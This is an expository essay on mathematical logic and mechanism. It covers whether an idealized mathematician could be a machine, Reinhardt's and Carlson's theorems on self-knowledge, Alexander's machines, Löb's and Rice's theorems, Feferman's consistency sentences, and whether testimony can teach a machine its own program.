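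Most of the axioms are easy to check. The system proves the truths of elementary logic, and its theorems are closed under modus ponens. Factivity becomes "if φ is true and the system proves φ, then φ", which is trivial. The system can prove this, so known factivity also holds. Known factivity would fail without the condition "φ is true", because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

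The system is in fact sound, so the words "φ is true, and" don't exclude any of its theorems. The sentences known in this sense are exactly those the system proves. Some program lists them, so WMT is true on this interpretation.

This imaginary mathematician can have the right program without being able to recognise it. To prove that the program lists exactly what they know, they would have to prove that everything the system proves is true, which requires a stronger system than the one that determines their knowledge. The mathematician is a machine and knows every instance of factivity, but SSMT is necessarily false of them.

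Reinhardt used the same method, with a further truth predicate in the formal system, to show that WMT is also consistent with EAT. This goes further than the usual objections to Lucas. Putnam and Benacerraf found a gap in his argument, which someone might still hope to fill. Reinhardt's theorem implies that no argument using only the axioms of EAT can refute mechanism, because those axioms would then be inconsistent with WMT.

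In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner argues that EAT appears to cover everything Lucas assumed. He says "appears" because Lucas and others who argue against mechanism don't state all their assumptions about knowledge and proof. To refute mechanism, they would need a stronger assumption or a different framework. Koellner suggests that they may have correctly seen that there is no program we can know to be our own, and wrongly concluded that no program is our own. In symbols, they may have proved that ∃e K (K = W_e) is false and taken this to show that ∃e (K = W_e) is false.

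The theorem gives little positive support to mechanism. The mathematician in Reinhardt's interpretation knows only what follows from PA and some axioms about truth, while working mathematicians also use set theory and are still looking for new axioms. The interpretation only has to show that EA does not exclude a machine. It remains open whether any program lists everything that people could prove.

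The interpretation also doesn't show that SMT is consistent. The set of known sentences is listable because the formal system is sound, and the mathematician can't prove that the system is sound. In an earlier version of his paper, Reinhardt claimed to prove that SMT is consistent with his axioms, but the logician Andrej Scedrov found an error in the proof. Reinhardt published the claim as a conjecture, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000.

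## What can a truthful machine consistently know about itself?

Carlson proved Reinhardt's conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000), showing that a mathematician can know both that everything they can prove is true and that some program has exactly their output. In 2014, Alexander described a machine that instead knows exactly which program it is. Everything this machine knows is true, but it doesn't know that everything it knows is true.

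These theorems represent a machine only by the sentences it knows. Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, imagines asking a machine to list everything it knows in the language of arithmetic with K added. Some program can produce that list, whatever else the machine is like, so we can study the list instead of the machine. "The machine knows φ" then means only that φ is on the list. The machine is truthful, or factive, if every sentence on the list is true.

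### What Carlson's machine knows

Carlson's machine has the axioms K1 to K4 and those of PA. It also has one further axiom for every condition φ(x) that the language can express:

∃e ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e)

In words, some program prints exactly the numbers that the machine can prove meet the condition. The machine knows all of its axioms, knows that it knows them, and so on, so K can go in front of any axiom any number of times. Putting K in front of the axiom above gives SMT, "I know that I am some machine".

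The machine knows exactly what follows from these axioms, so Kφ means "φ follows from the axioms". Many of the axioms are themselves claims about what the axioms imply. Carlson proved that all the axioms are true under this reading of K. This result is stronger than consistency, because consistent axioms can still be false.

The machine expresses its truthfulness in infinitely many sentences, "if I know φ, then φ", one for each φ, and has no single sentence meaning "everything I know is true". *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) calls this knowing something in a local sense. The machine also knows in this sense that it is some machine, one condition at a time.

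Even so, the machine knows that it is consistent. One of the sentences it knows is "if I know that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". It can prove that 0 and 1 are different, so it concludes that it doesn't know that 0 = 1. An inconsistent machine would know every sentence, including 0 = 1. Gödel's second theorem doesn't rule this out, because the machine doesn't know its index e and so can't turn "I am consistent" into the sentence Con(W_e). Benacerraf is in the same position when he reasons about "the machine I am".

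### Why the proof is hard

To prove the theorem, we have to check that each axiom is true when K means "follows from the axioms". Most of the checks are short. K2 is true because anything that follows by modus ponens from consequences of the axioms is also a consequence. The claims that some program exists are true because the axioms fit a few fixed patterns, so a program can list the axioms and everything they imply.

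The difficulty comes from factivity, the axiom that whatever follows from the axioms is true. Logic leads from truths only to truths, so factivity would be obvious if we already knew that the axioms were true. But factivity is one of those axioms, so arguing for it this way is circular.

We can't assume that the circle is harmless. If we replace "some program" in Carlson's axioms with a particular program, factivity looks as harmless as before, but Reinhardt's refutation of SSMT shows that the new axioms can't all be true. A proof of Carlson's theorem must therefore use something that distinguishes his axioms from the new ones.

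The interpretation of K from Reinhardt's proof that WMT is consistent doesn't help either. There, Kφ means "φ is true and follows from the axioms", which makes factivity trivial. But the claims about programs are no longer easy to check, because a program can list the consequences of the axioms, while K covers only the true ones. If all the axioms are true, the program lists exactly what K covers, but the truth of the axioms is what we are trying to prove.

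### Knowledge in stages

Carlson avoided the circle by dividing the machine's knowledge into stages. He replaced K with many operators, written K^α and read "known by stage α". When one operator occurs inside another, the inner one must have the earlier stage. The method is easiest to follow in Alexander's *Fast-collapsing theories* (2018), which uses it to prove a weaker version of the theorem.

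At stage 0, the machine uses only axioms about numbers. At each later stage, it can also use axioms about what it knew at earlier stages, including "if I knew φ at stage 0, then φ". We can therefore check that the axioms are true one stage at a time. For example, consider the axiom "if I knew φ at stage 5, then φ". If the machine knew φ at stage 5, then φ follows from axioms that mention only stages 0 to 4. We have already checked that those axioms are true, so φ is true too.

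This gives many kinds of knowledge, each covering only what came before, while Carlson's theorem is about a single kind, K. To remove the stage numbers at the end, we need stages after which the machine learns nothing more about earlier stages. Finite stages don't guarantee this, because each adds new axioms.

The construction therefore uses ordinals, which are numbers that continue counting beyond the whole numbers. After all the whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, ω·3, and eventually ω·ω. Every descending sequence of ordinals ends, so if any axiom were false, there would be an earliest stage with a false axiom. The argument about stage 5 still rules this out.

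In Alexander's version, the machine knows by stage ω every sentence it will ever prove that mentions only finite stages. Suppose it proves a sentence that mentions only stage 3, but the proof also mentions stages 7, ω + 2 and ω·5. We can replace ω + 2 with 8 and ω·5 with 9 throughout the proof. The stages are still in the same order, and the axioms are the same for any stages in that order, so the result is still a proof. It mentions only finite stages, so the machine already knew the sentence by stage ω. Every proof is finite, so we can always replace its later stages with finite ones in this way. The same argument works at ω·2, ω·3 and the other multiples of ω.

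When one K occurs inside another in a sentence, we can label the inner one ω and the outer one ω·2. Both operators give the same answer for any sentence about finite stages, because nothing new about those stages appears after ω. We can therefore erase the labels and treat the two as a single K. Since the labelled axioms are true, the unlabelled ones are too.

In Carlson's proof, the machine catches up only at multiples of a much larger ordinal, ε₀, which is the first ordinal beyond ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The check covers all stages below ε₀·ω and relies on difficult results about the structure of the ordinals that Carlson published in 1999.

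### What the simpler proof shows

Alexander's check stops at ω·ω and needs none of those results, but his machine knows less about its own reasoning. It lacks K4, "if I know something, I know that I know it". It also knows K2, the principle that Kψ follows from K(φ → ψ) and Kφ, only when φ has no more layers of K than ψ.

To see the reason for the restriction, let ψ be any sentence and let φ be Kψ. By K2, if the machine knows "if I know ψ, then ψ", and also knows that it knows ψ, then it knows ψ. When we add stages, the two assumptions might concern what the machine knew at stage 1, while the conclusion is that it knew ψ at stage 0. This doesn't follow, because the machine might not have known at stage 0 what it knew at stage 1. The unrestricted form of K2 is still true of the finished machine, but the machine doesn't have to know it.

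Alexander kept known factivity unchanged. This surprised him because factivity was the only axiom for which Carlson had needed the sophisticated methods. So knowing that one is truthful doesn't by itself require the large ordinals. They seem to be needed when the machine must also fully know how it reasons.

The simpler proof also shows why a machine can consistently know both "I am some machine" and "I am truthful". Alexander calls a set of axioms generic if it is true of every machine that has those axioms, no matter what else the machine knows. (His proof uses a stricter definition that accounts for the stages.) "Some program lists what I know" is generic because, for every machine, some program lists what it knows. In *Self-referential theories*, he concludes that this self-knowledge depends very little on the other axioms we choose. His main theorem in *Fast-collapsing theories* is that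 a machine whose knowledge is generic in the stricter sense can learn that it is truthful and remain truthful.

The statement "Program 417 lists what I know" is not generic, because even if it is true of a machine now, it becomes false once the machine gets a new axiom that program 417 does not list. A machine that knows its exact program therefore needs a different construction, in which the program already accounts for the axiom that names it.

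### A program that prints its own text

That construction depends on a theorem about programs that refer to themselves. The simplest example is a program that prints its own text. This looks impossible at first, because an instruction to print some text would have to contain that text, which would have to contain the instruction, and so on forever. The solution is to use the same words twice:

*Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

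Anyone who follows this instruction writes the quoted words once without quotation marks and once with them, which reproduces the instruction itself. Programmers can use the same method to write a program that prints its own code in any ordinary programming language. They store part of the program as text, then use that text both as something to print and as a description of how to print it.

A program that can reconstruct its own text can do other things with it too, such as count the letters or calculate its own index. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, makes this general. Suppose that f is any mechanical method that takes a program's index and produces the index of a program, which may be different. Then there is a number n for which the two programs have the same output:

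W_n = W_f(n)

One such program reconstructs its own text, calculates its own index n, and uses the method to find f(n). It then runs program f(n) and prints whatever that program prints. For the self-printing program, f(n) is the index of a program that prints the text of program n.

Under the theorem, programs n and f(n) must have the same output, but their numbers and instructions may differ. Matching outputs are enough here, because knowing "which machine I am" means knowing an index for one's output.

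### A machine that knows its own program

For every number n, Alexander wrote down a set of axioms called Σ(n). It contains:

- K1, K2 and K4, together with a technical axiom about logical truths that mention particular numbers;
- the axioms of PA, with induction extended to conditions that mention K;
- for every sentence φ, the axiom "I know φ if and only if program n prints φ";
- each of these axioms with K in front of it, any number of times.

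(For formulas with a variable, program n prints pairs, each made up of a formula and a number.) Factivity isn't on the list.

For most values of n, the third kind of axiom is false. For example, if program n stops without printing anything, then Σ(n) implies that the machine knows nothing. But Σ(n) also implies that the machine knows the axioms of PA, so Σ(n) is inconsistent. We need a program n that prints exactly what follows from Σ(n), even though we can't write down Σ(n) until we have n.

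The recursion theorem solves this problem. Given any n, we can mechanically write a program that lists everything that follows from Σ(n). Let f(n) be the index of that program. By the theorem, some n satisfies W_n = W_f(n), so program n lists exactly the consequences of Σ(n), which are all that Alexander's machine knows.

We can now check that all the axioms are true when Kφ means "φ follows from Σ(n)":

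1. K1 holds because logical truths follow from any axioms, and K2 holds because the consequences are closed under modus ponens.
2. The axioms of PA hold because the machine's numbers are the ordinary whole numbers. K has a definite meaning for each of them, so induction also works for conditions that mention K.
3. For K4, suppose that φ follows from Σ(n). The proof uses finitely many axioms, and Σ(n) contains each of them with K in front. By K1, the machine knows that these axioms imply φ. It can then use K2 to show that it knows φ, so Kφ follows from Σ(n) too.
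4. "I know φ if and only if program n prints φ" is true because we chose n to make it true.
5. If φ is an axiom, then φ follows from Σ(n), so Kφ is true. The same reasoning applies to KKφ and so on.

Everything in Σ(n) is therefore true, and deduction from truths yields only truths, so everything the machine knows is true, which means the machine is factive. The argument isn't circular this time, because factivity was not one of the axioms to check. Alexander remarks in *The Rule of Global Necessitation* that this is why his task was so much easier than Carlson's.

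If we now add factivity to Σ(n), with K in front of it as well, the new axioms have new consequences, so the old n is no longer correct. We can apply the recursion theorem again to get a new n whose program prints exactly what follows from the new axioms. But by Reinhardt's argument these axioms are inconsistent for every n, so the program prints every sentence, including false ones, and the machine is no longer truthful even though it has correctly identified its program.

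*Fast-collapsing theories* describes the same trade-off in terms of generic axioms. A machine with only generic knowledge can learn its exact program and stay truthful. If its axioms are generic in the stricter sense, it can instead learn that it is truthful. Learning either fact makes its knowledge no longer generic, because the description of its program becomes wrong if it learns something new, and the claim that it is truthful becomes false if it learns something false.

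### PA and Löb's theorem

PA has much the same kind of self-knowledge as Alexander's machine. We can describe PA's axioms and rules exactly in the language of arithmetic, which is how Gödel could write Con(PA). PA can then prove a great deal about what it proves. For example, whenever it proves a sentence A, it also proves "PA proves A". PA is also sound, but it can't prove in general that what it proves is true.

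M. H. Löb worked out exactly when Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that a statement holds if PA proves it. Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence that states its own provability, the opposite of Gödel's sentence G, is provable. Löb answered in 1955 that PA does prove Henkin's sentence. His proof established what is now called Löb's theorem: if PA proves "if PA proves A, then A", then PA proves A.

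The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose that PA proves "if PA proves A, then A" but does not prove A. Then we can add the negation of A to PA without creating a contradiction. Call the enlarged system P. P also proves "if PA proves A, then A", and since it has the negation of A as an axiom, it proves "PA does not prove A". It is easy to prove in PA that this statement is equivalent to the consistency of P. So P proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption that PA does not prove A.

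PA therefore proves "if PA proves A, then A" only when it also proves A. It proves this conditional for "2 + 2 = 4" because it proves that 2 + 2 = 4. It can't prove it for "0 = 1", since that would amount to proving Con(PA). PA can prove the conditional for the Riemann Hypothesis only if it can prove the hypothesis itself.

Löb's theorem also applies to Alexander's machine, because Σ(n) contains everything the proof needs: enough arithmetic, an exact description of the machine's own output, and principles like K2 and K4 for that output. The machine therefore knows "if I know φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already knows, so it doesn't know that it will never prove 0 = 1. Carlson's machine does know this. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no exact description of its output. Repeating Löb's proof would require a sentence that refers to its own provability, and we can't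 use Gödel's method to construct one from the operator K alone.

Aldini, Fano and Graziani (2015), in *A note on knowing machines*, argue that a machine like Alexander's knows a little about its own truthfulness. They consider the program that prints a number x whenever the machine can prove x ∈ W_x. If e is the program's index, the machine knows that K(e ∈ W_e) holds if and only if e ∈ W_e does. It therefore knows one instance of factivity, "if I know that e ∈ W_e, then e ∈ W_e". They conclude that the machine knows that what it proves is sound with respect to its own code.

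The derivation is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. The sentence e ∈ W_e amounts to "I can prove this sentence", which is the kind Henkin asked about, and the machine can prove it by Löb's theorem. Like the instance of factivity for 2 + 2 = 4, this one gives the machine no reason to trust anything it hasn't already proved.

### Which combinations are possible

A machine can know nothing about its program, know that some program has its output, or know exactly which program does. In each case it may or may not know that it is truthful. A truthful machine can have five of these six combinations:

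| What it knows about its program | It does not know that it is truthful | It knows that it is truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Possible: a machine that has only the axioms of PA | Possible: a machine for which Kφ means "φ is true and follows from the axioms" |
| That some program has its output | Possible: Carlson's axioms without factivity | Possible: Carlson's machine |
| Exactly which program has its output | Possible: Alexander's machine | Impossible: Reinhardt's refutation of SSMT |

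The theorems don't settle which of these combinations best describes an idealized mathematician. If the mathematician is a machine, they can't know both that they are truthful and which program they are running. Which of the two it is reasonable to take away is a philosophical question.

The usual view is that we can't give up known factivity. Truth is part of the meaning of "know", so anyone who understands the word can see that whatever they know is true. If that is right, the mathematician can't know their program.

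In *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, Alexander argues that known factivity deserves more suspicion. We normally put K in front of a sentence we have proved because the mathematician could follow our proof. But they can follow it only if they accept its axioms, so known factivity needs its own defence.

He points out that known factivity plays a part in several paradoxes. It is one of three principles behind the paradox that David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960, and he regards the other two as practically unassailable. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that belief can cause a similar problem. Given the usual principles of logic and introspection, someone who believes of each sentence that it is true if they believe it will end up believing every sentence. But these results are weak evidence here because they treat K as a predicate of sentences. Carlson and Alexander both treat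 it as an operator, and Carlson's machine shows that known factivity is consistent in that setting as long as the machine doesn't know its program.

Alexander's best argument comes from Gödel's 1951 lecture. A mathematician might have good reasons outside mathematics to think that everything they can prove is true, such as a long record of proofs that have held up. They would then know they are truthful without being able to prove it. Alexander cites Gödel's distinction between objective and subjective mathematics to support this, but Gödel's footnote about empirical grounds supports it more directly.

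The argument is reasonable if K means "provable", as it does for Gödel. It doesn't work if K means "known in any way", because K would then include the mathematician's empirical knowledge. The choice between the two machines therefore depends partly on which kind of knowledge we want K to describe.

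## Why might a mind fail to recognise its own program when shown it?

Suppose an idealized mathematician is a machine, and program e prints exactly the statements they can prove. They might see the machine at work but have no access to its code, read the code but be unable to tell what it prints, or know what it prints but be unable to show that all of it is true. If the mathematician knows that they prove only truths, the third obstacle stops them from recognising e as their own program, because recognising it would prove that everything e prints is true.

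### The black box

Benacerraf's observer watches theorems come out of a sealed machine. Suppose the first thousand are all theorems of PA. The machine may be listing PA's theorems, or it may be listing those of second-order arithmetic without yet having reached one that PA can't prove. It may also contain only these thousand sentences and be about to stop. And for every number n above a thousand, there is a program that prints the first n theorems on PA's list and then 0 = 1. Infinitely many programs with different outputs therefore fit what the observer has seen, and the same will be true after a million theorems.

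The problem is no easier when the machine is oneself. Benacerraf remarks that a person's actual output is "finite, very finite". No evidence could strictly refute the claim that a person's mathematics is just a long list, although explaining everything the person does that way might become very complicated. Benacerraf sets this aside and assumes, as Lucas does, that it makes sense to credit a person with rules that have infinitely many consequences.

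Unlimited patience doesn't help the observer, because at every moment they have seen only finitely many theorems. Opening the box does.

### Reading the code without knowing what it prints

A program's text determines everything the program will print, but a reader may be unable to work out what that is. Program A searches for pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. It prints 1 when it finds the first pair, 2 when it finds the second, and so on. Program B just prints 1, 2, 3 and so on. Both are a few lines long, and they have the same output exactly if there are infinitely many such pairs. Proving that the outputs match would therefore prove the twin prime conjecture, which has been open since the nineteenth century.

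Henry Gordon Rice published a general result about such questions in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on a program's output and that some programs have and others lack. It says that no program can take an arbitrary index and always answer correctly whether the program with that index has the property. Examples of such properties are "prints only truths" and "has the same output as program 417". The theorem doesn't apply to "is more than a thousand instructions long", which depends on the program's text and can be checked by counting.

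The proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program calculate its own index. Suppose a program D could always correctly determine whether a program has the property. Let A be a program that has the property and B one that lacks it. We can then write a new program that calculates its own index and runs D on it. If D outputs yes, the new program copies the output of B. If D outputs no, it copies the output of A. Either way D is wrong about the new program, so no such D exists.

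In 1936 Turing proved that no program can always tell whether a given program will ever stop. Deciding whether two programs have the same output is even harder than this "halting problem". If a program stops, we can find that out by running it, but running two programs may never show us whether their outputs match. We may have to check infinitely many sentences to confirm that they do. Confirming that they differ requires a sentence that one program prints and the other never will, and as long as the other program is still running, it might print that sentence later.

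Even an oracle that correctly answered every halting question would not always let us tell whether two programs print the same sentences. We could take each sentence that either program prints and ask the oracle whether a search for it in the other's output would ever stop. This would eventually find any difference, but if the outputs matched, we could go on asking forever. No other way of using the oracle settles every case.

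A machine can still know its own program. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but recognising one's own requires only one fact about one program. Alexander's machine knows such a fact. It can't recognise every program that produces its output, nor can any other truthful machine whose output is infinite.

To see why, let q be any program. We can write another program that prints the machine's theorems one by one, but stops for good as soon as q stops. Its output is exactly the machine's if q never stops, and only a finite part of it if q does. A machine that could recognise every program with its own output could therefore list every q that never stops. We can already list the programs that do stop, by running all programs in parallel. We could then solve the halting problem by waiting to see which list a given program appeared on.

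There is a more natural example of a program that PA can't recognise as its own. PA combines a sequence of weaker systems, each allowing induction for more complicated conditions than the last, and a program can list PA's theorems by adding these systems one at a time. Henk and Pakhomov (2016), in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*, study a slow version of this program, introduced by S.-D. Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann, which computes a function F at n before adding the nth system. F grows extremely fast, and its definition uses ε₀, the ordinal that also appears in Carlson's proof. Every one of these calculations finishes, so the slow program eventually lists all of PA's theorems, but PA can't prove that every calculation finishes.

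Suppose a mathematician knows only what PA proves, and someone shows them both programs. The mathematician can prove that the ordinary one lists PA's theorems. They can also prove that everything the slow one prints is a theorem of PA, but not that it prints every theorem, because they can't prove that it won't get stuck in some calculation and leave most of them out.

### Knowing what a program prints, but not whether it is true

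Koellner's system PA + R, which adds the Riemann Hypothesis to PA, raises a different difficulty because we don't know whether the hypothesis is true. We can easily say what the system's program prints, which is everything that follows from PA's axioms and the hypothesis.

Certifying that PA + R is consistent requires settling the Riemann hypothesis, which is true exactly when every positive whole number passes a certain test. In 2002, Jeffrey Lagarias found a version of the test that needs little more than school mathematics. A number n passes if the sum of its divisors is no larger than H + e^H × ln H, where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. The divisors of 12 add up to 28 and the bound is about 28.32, so 12 only just passes.

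When Koellner published the example in 2018, the Riemann hypothesis was a famous open problem, but it appears to have been proved since. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's AI model, Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent programs checked the proof and confirmed that the statement it proves is the Riemann hypothesis and that it makes no extra unproven assumptions.

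PA + R now has a certificate, 167 years after Riemann stated the hypothesis. The certificate depends on Lean's axioms, which are much stronger than PA's. For this purpose the axioms need only be consistent, not true, because if some number failed the test, Lean could prove that it failed, and its axioms would contradict each other. Few mathematicians doubt that the axioms are consistent, but if they are, the second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove it from those axioms alone.

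The extra axiom could instead be the consistency sentence of ZFC, the standard system of set theory. By the same reasoning as for PA + R, PA with this axiom is consistent if and only if ZFC is. Anyone can write the program, but certifying it requires an argument that goes beyond ZFC.

Such an argument only has to use something that the système it certifies lacks. It doesn't have to come from a system that is stronger in every respect. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) points out that one could prove Con(PA) in a system neither weaker nor stronger than PA, by starting from a modest theory of arithmetic and adding axioms that PA can't prove but that people can examine and accept one by one.

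The mathematician doesn't have that option when the program is their own, because any axiom they could examine and accept is already part of K, and so of the program's output.

### The same axioms under another description

Whether a system can prove its own consistency also depends on how we describe its axioms. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) calls the first theorem extensional and the second highly intensional. The first depends only on which sentences the system can prove, while the second depends on which sentence we use to express the system's consistency.

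A crude example of the problem is a program that lists PA's theorems but has an added instruction never to print 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the instruction doesn't change the output. PA can easily prove that this program never prints 0 = 1, since the instruction forbids it. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because his consistency sentence concerns what follows from the sentences a program prints. If PA were inconsistent, the new program would still print other sentences that lead to 0 = 1 within a step or two.

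The logician Solomon Feferman found a subtler trick, which leaves the rules of logic alone and changes only the description of the axioms. In *My route to arithmetization*, he recalls being troubled that one can define the same set of axioms in arithmetic in many ways that are not equivalent, so it was unclear what "the" consistency sentence of a system was supposed to be.

Feferman's *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting* (1960) gives a description under which PA does prove that "its" axioms are consistent. Suppose PA's axioms are listed in order of their code numbers. Under the ordinary description, x counts if it is an axiom of PA. Under Feferman's, the axioms up to and including x must also be consistent with each other, so the description picks out the longest consistent stretch at the start of the list.

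Suppose a contradiction followed from axioms that fit this description. The proof would use only finitely many of them, so one would come last in the order. Since that axiom fits the description, all the axioms up to it are consistent with each other. But these include every axiom in the proof, so no contradiction could follow from them. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves Feferman's consistency sentence.

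PA is consistent, so the longest consistent stretch is the whole list, and both descriptions pick out the same axioms. For any particular axiom, PA can even prove that it fits Feferman's description, because PA proves that each finite part of itself is consistent. But PA can't prove the general statement that every axiom of PA fits the description, because that statement, together with Feferman's consistency sentence, would give a proof of Con(PA).

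The trick works just as well on an inconsistent list. If we add 0 = 1 to PA's axioms, Feferman's description covers only the axioms before the contradiction arises, and PA still proves that those are consistent. A sentence that PA can prove whether or not the list is consistent gives us no reason to trust the list. So Feferman's result doesn't refute Gödel, but it shows that the second theorem needs careful wording. In the wording Feferman supplied, the theorem holds for every description that amounts to "some program eventually prints x".

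His own description does not have this form. To turn it into a program, we would have to make sure, before accepting each axiom, that no contradiction follows from the axioms so far, but a search for a contradiction ends only if it finds one. Only someone who knows that PA is consistent can get a program from the description, by skipping the search and using PA's ordinary program. The description is therefore not a transparent name in Benacerraf's sense.

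*The Unprovability of Consistency* lists three conditions on "provable" that are enough for the second theorem. The third resembles K4 and requires PA to be able to prove that, if it proves a statement, it also proves that it proves that statement. Feferman's description still meets the first two conditions, so it must fail the third.

Benacerraf says that if he is a machine that doesn't know its program, he can prove his own consistency, but "not in an arithmetic way", and "not using my own proof predicate". Feferman's example separates these two qualifications and shows that the first is unnecessary. His consistency sentence is arithmetical, and it is about a set of axioms that is in fact PA's. It doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem because it doesn't describe those axioms by a program that lists them.

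Under the ordinary description, the mathematician limited to PA can tell that the axioms are PA's but can't prove them consistent. Feferman's description lets them prove the axioms consistent, but they can't tell that these are all of PA's axioms, so they can't combine the two results into a proof that PA is consistent.

*The Provability of Consistency* (2019) argues that the second theorem rules out only a proof of the particular formula Con(PA), and that one can still prove PA's consistency using ordinary arithmetical reasoning that PA can formalize. It treats consistency as something to establish for each derivation in PA, and gives a method for showing that any given derivation doesn't end in a contradiction. The method does establish this for each derivation, but to conclude the single statement that no derivation ends in a contradiction, one must also accept that what PA proves about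 each derivation is true. PA can't prove that in general, so the mathematician limited to PA still can't prove the single statement.

### Does size matter?

Benacerraf suggested that he might be a machine with a program too complex for him to discover. Complexity is a good reason to expect difficulty in practice. Nobody can work out a person's mathematics from a map of their neurons, and engineers have similar trouble with trained neural networks, even though they can freely inspect the numbers in them. Gödel and Reinhardt identified a different difficulty.

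PA's program fits on a few pages, but a mathematician limited to PA can't prove it sound. Making a program longer doesn't necessarily make it harder to certify, either. If we padded PA's program with ten million instructions that do nothing, anyone who noticed the padding could remove it and certify the rest as before.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is an extreme case of practical difficulty. It runs to about 17 million lines, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it. Real mathematicians who rely on it are trusting computers, so their grounds for believing that PA + R is consistent are partly empirical. An idealized mathematician could read all 17 million lines. The difficulty may shrink for real mathematicians too. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a rival draft of 900 pages,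 written without AI, that other mathematicians are still working through.

Unlimited time and paper would remove some obstacles, such as the difficulty of reading a long program, but not others. A truthful machine that knows it is truthful still could not prove its own program sound, because the theorems already apply to a mathematician with unlimited time and paper.

Complexity is also hard to prove. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a limit, such that the system can't prove of any particular text that the shortest program generating it is longer than the limit. *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that for ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics, and programs written in Python, the limit is well under 10,000 characters. Someone given a million characters of code and told that it was their own program could see that it was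 long, but could not prove in ZFC that no program of 20,000 characters would generate the same text. If complexity hides Benacerraf's program from him, he may have good evidence that it does, but he can't prove it in ZFC.

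## Could a mind learn its program from evidence or from another mind?

A mathematician limited to PA cannot prove that PA is consistent, but one who works in ZFC can. Suppose a student is a machine running program e, whose output, W_e, is exactly the set of PA's theorems. The teacher who built the student can prove everything that follows from ZFC, including that e lists PA's theorems and that they are all true. If the student can't prove these facts alone, perhaps the teacher can tell the student.

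### Testimony and proof

The teacher might begin by showing the student a proof of Con(W_e) from the axioms of ZFC. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the student can check this one and then prove "ZFC proves Con(W_e)". But to conclude Con(W_e), the student also needs some assurance that ZFC doesn't prove falsehoods of this kind, and PA can't provide it. The student can prove only that if ZFC is consistent, W_e is too.

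The student might instead take the teacher's word for it. Most people learn most of their mathematics this way, and it is often reasonable, though the belief is only as reliable as the teacher. The student then has a good reason to believe that W_e is consistent, but still can't prove it. K contains only what the student can prove, so K hasn't changed, and the second incompleteness theorem doesn't rule out the belief.

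*Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments* (Buechner, 2020) discusses a recent argument by Roger Penrose about this kind of trust. Penrose says that mathematicians have to trust the rules they use, and that once they trust a system, they can prove its consistency in a stronger one. Buechner replies that this gives people no advantage over machines unless Penrose can show that a machine cannot trust. The student is a machine, and it might have learned from long experience that the teacher is usually right.

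Third, the student could adopt Con(W_e) as a new axiom. The student can then prove more than before, so W_e is no longer its output. What the teacher said about program e is still true, but only of the student before it adopted the axiom. If the teacher then announced the new program and its consistency, and the student adopted that as an axiom too, the new announcement would go out of date in the same way.

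A truthful teacher could not use Kleene's recursion theorem to allow for this in advance, because that would mean recommending a false axiom. By the theorem, there is a number n such that program n prints exactly what follows from PA together with the axiom Con(W_n). The teacher could correctly say, "Adopt the axiom Con(W_n), and program n will have your output." But the student could then prove the consistency sentence of their own program, so by the second incompleteness theorem their output would be inconsistent, and the new axiom would be false.

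An idealized mathematician is harder to teach than this student, because K already includes every axiom they could establish for themselves. If they are machine e, a teacher who has proved Con(W_e) can tell the mathematician that it is true, but the mathematician will have to trust the teacher.

### "Machine e is sound" and "I am machine e"

Suppose a catalogue gives the program of each of a thousand machines and describes each program as sound. One of the machines reads the catalogue and believes it. The machine now has detailed information about every program, including its own, but it may have no idea which entry describes it. More detail in the entries may not help. The machine needs a different sort of information, such as "you are number 417".

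In epistemic arithmetic, "machine e is sound" becomes, for each sentence φ, "if program e prints φ, then φ", which doesn't contain the knowledge operator K. "I am machine e" becomes, for each φ, "I know φ if and only if program e prints φ", which does contain K, because K always stands for the speaker's own knowledge. A machine that believes it is e, and knows that whatever it knows is true, can infer that program e is sound. It can't infer that it is e from the soundness of e, because many programs are sound and it isn't running most of them.

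Benacerraf's result about copies shows that a machine can't prove its own program sound, even if it doesn't realise the program is its own. The machine in the hall can accept the whole catalogue on testimony, but it can't prove every entry, because one of the thousand states that the machine's own program is sound.

### Why two machines cannot certify each other

The teacher could prove the student's program consistent because the teacher had stronger axioms. If two machines are both consistent and have enough arithmetic, they can't act as each other's teacher, with each proving the other's consistency.

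Let the machines be A and B, with programs a and b. Suppose that both outputs contain PA and everything that follows from them by logic. Suppose also that A proves Con(W_b) and B proves Con(W_a). Then A can reason as follows:

1. B proves Con(W_a). A can establish this by running program b until it prints that sentence.
2. Suppose that W_a is inconsistent. Then some finite derivation leads from sentences in W_a to 0 = 1. B could find it by running program a, and would then prove that W_a is inconsistent.
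3. B would have proved both Con(W_a) and its negation, so W_b would be inconsistent. Therefore, if W_a is inconsistent, so is W_b.
4. But W_b is consistent, as A has proved. Therefore W_a is consistent.

PA can prove all of this, so A proves Con(W_a). By the second incompleteness theorem, A is inconsistent. The same argument with the roles of A and B exchanged shows that B is inconsistent too.

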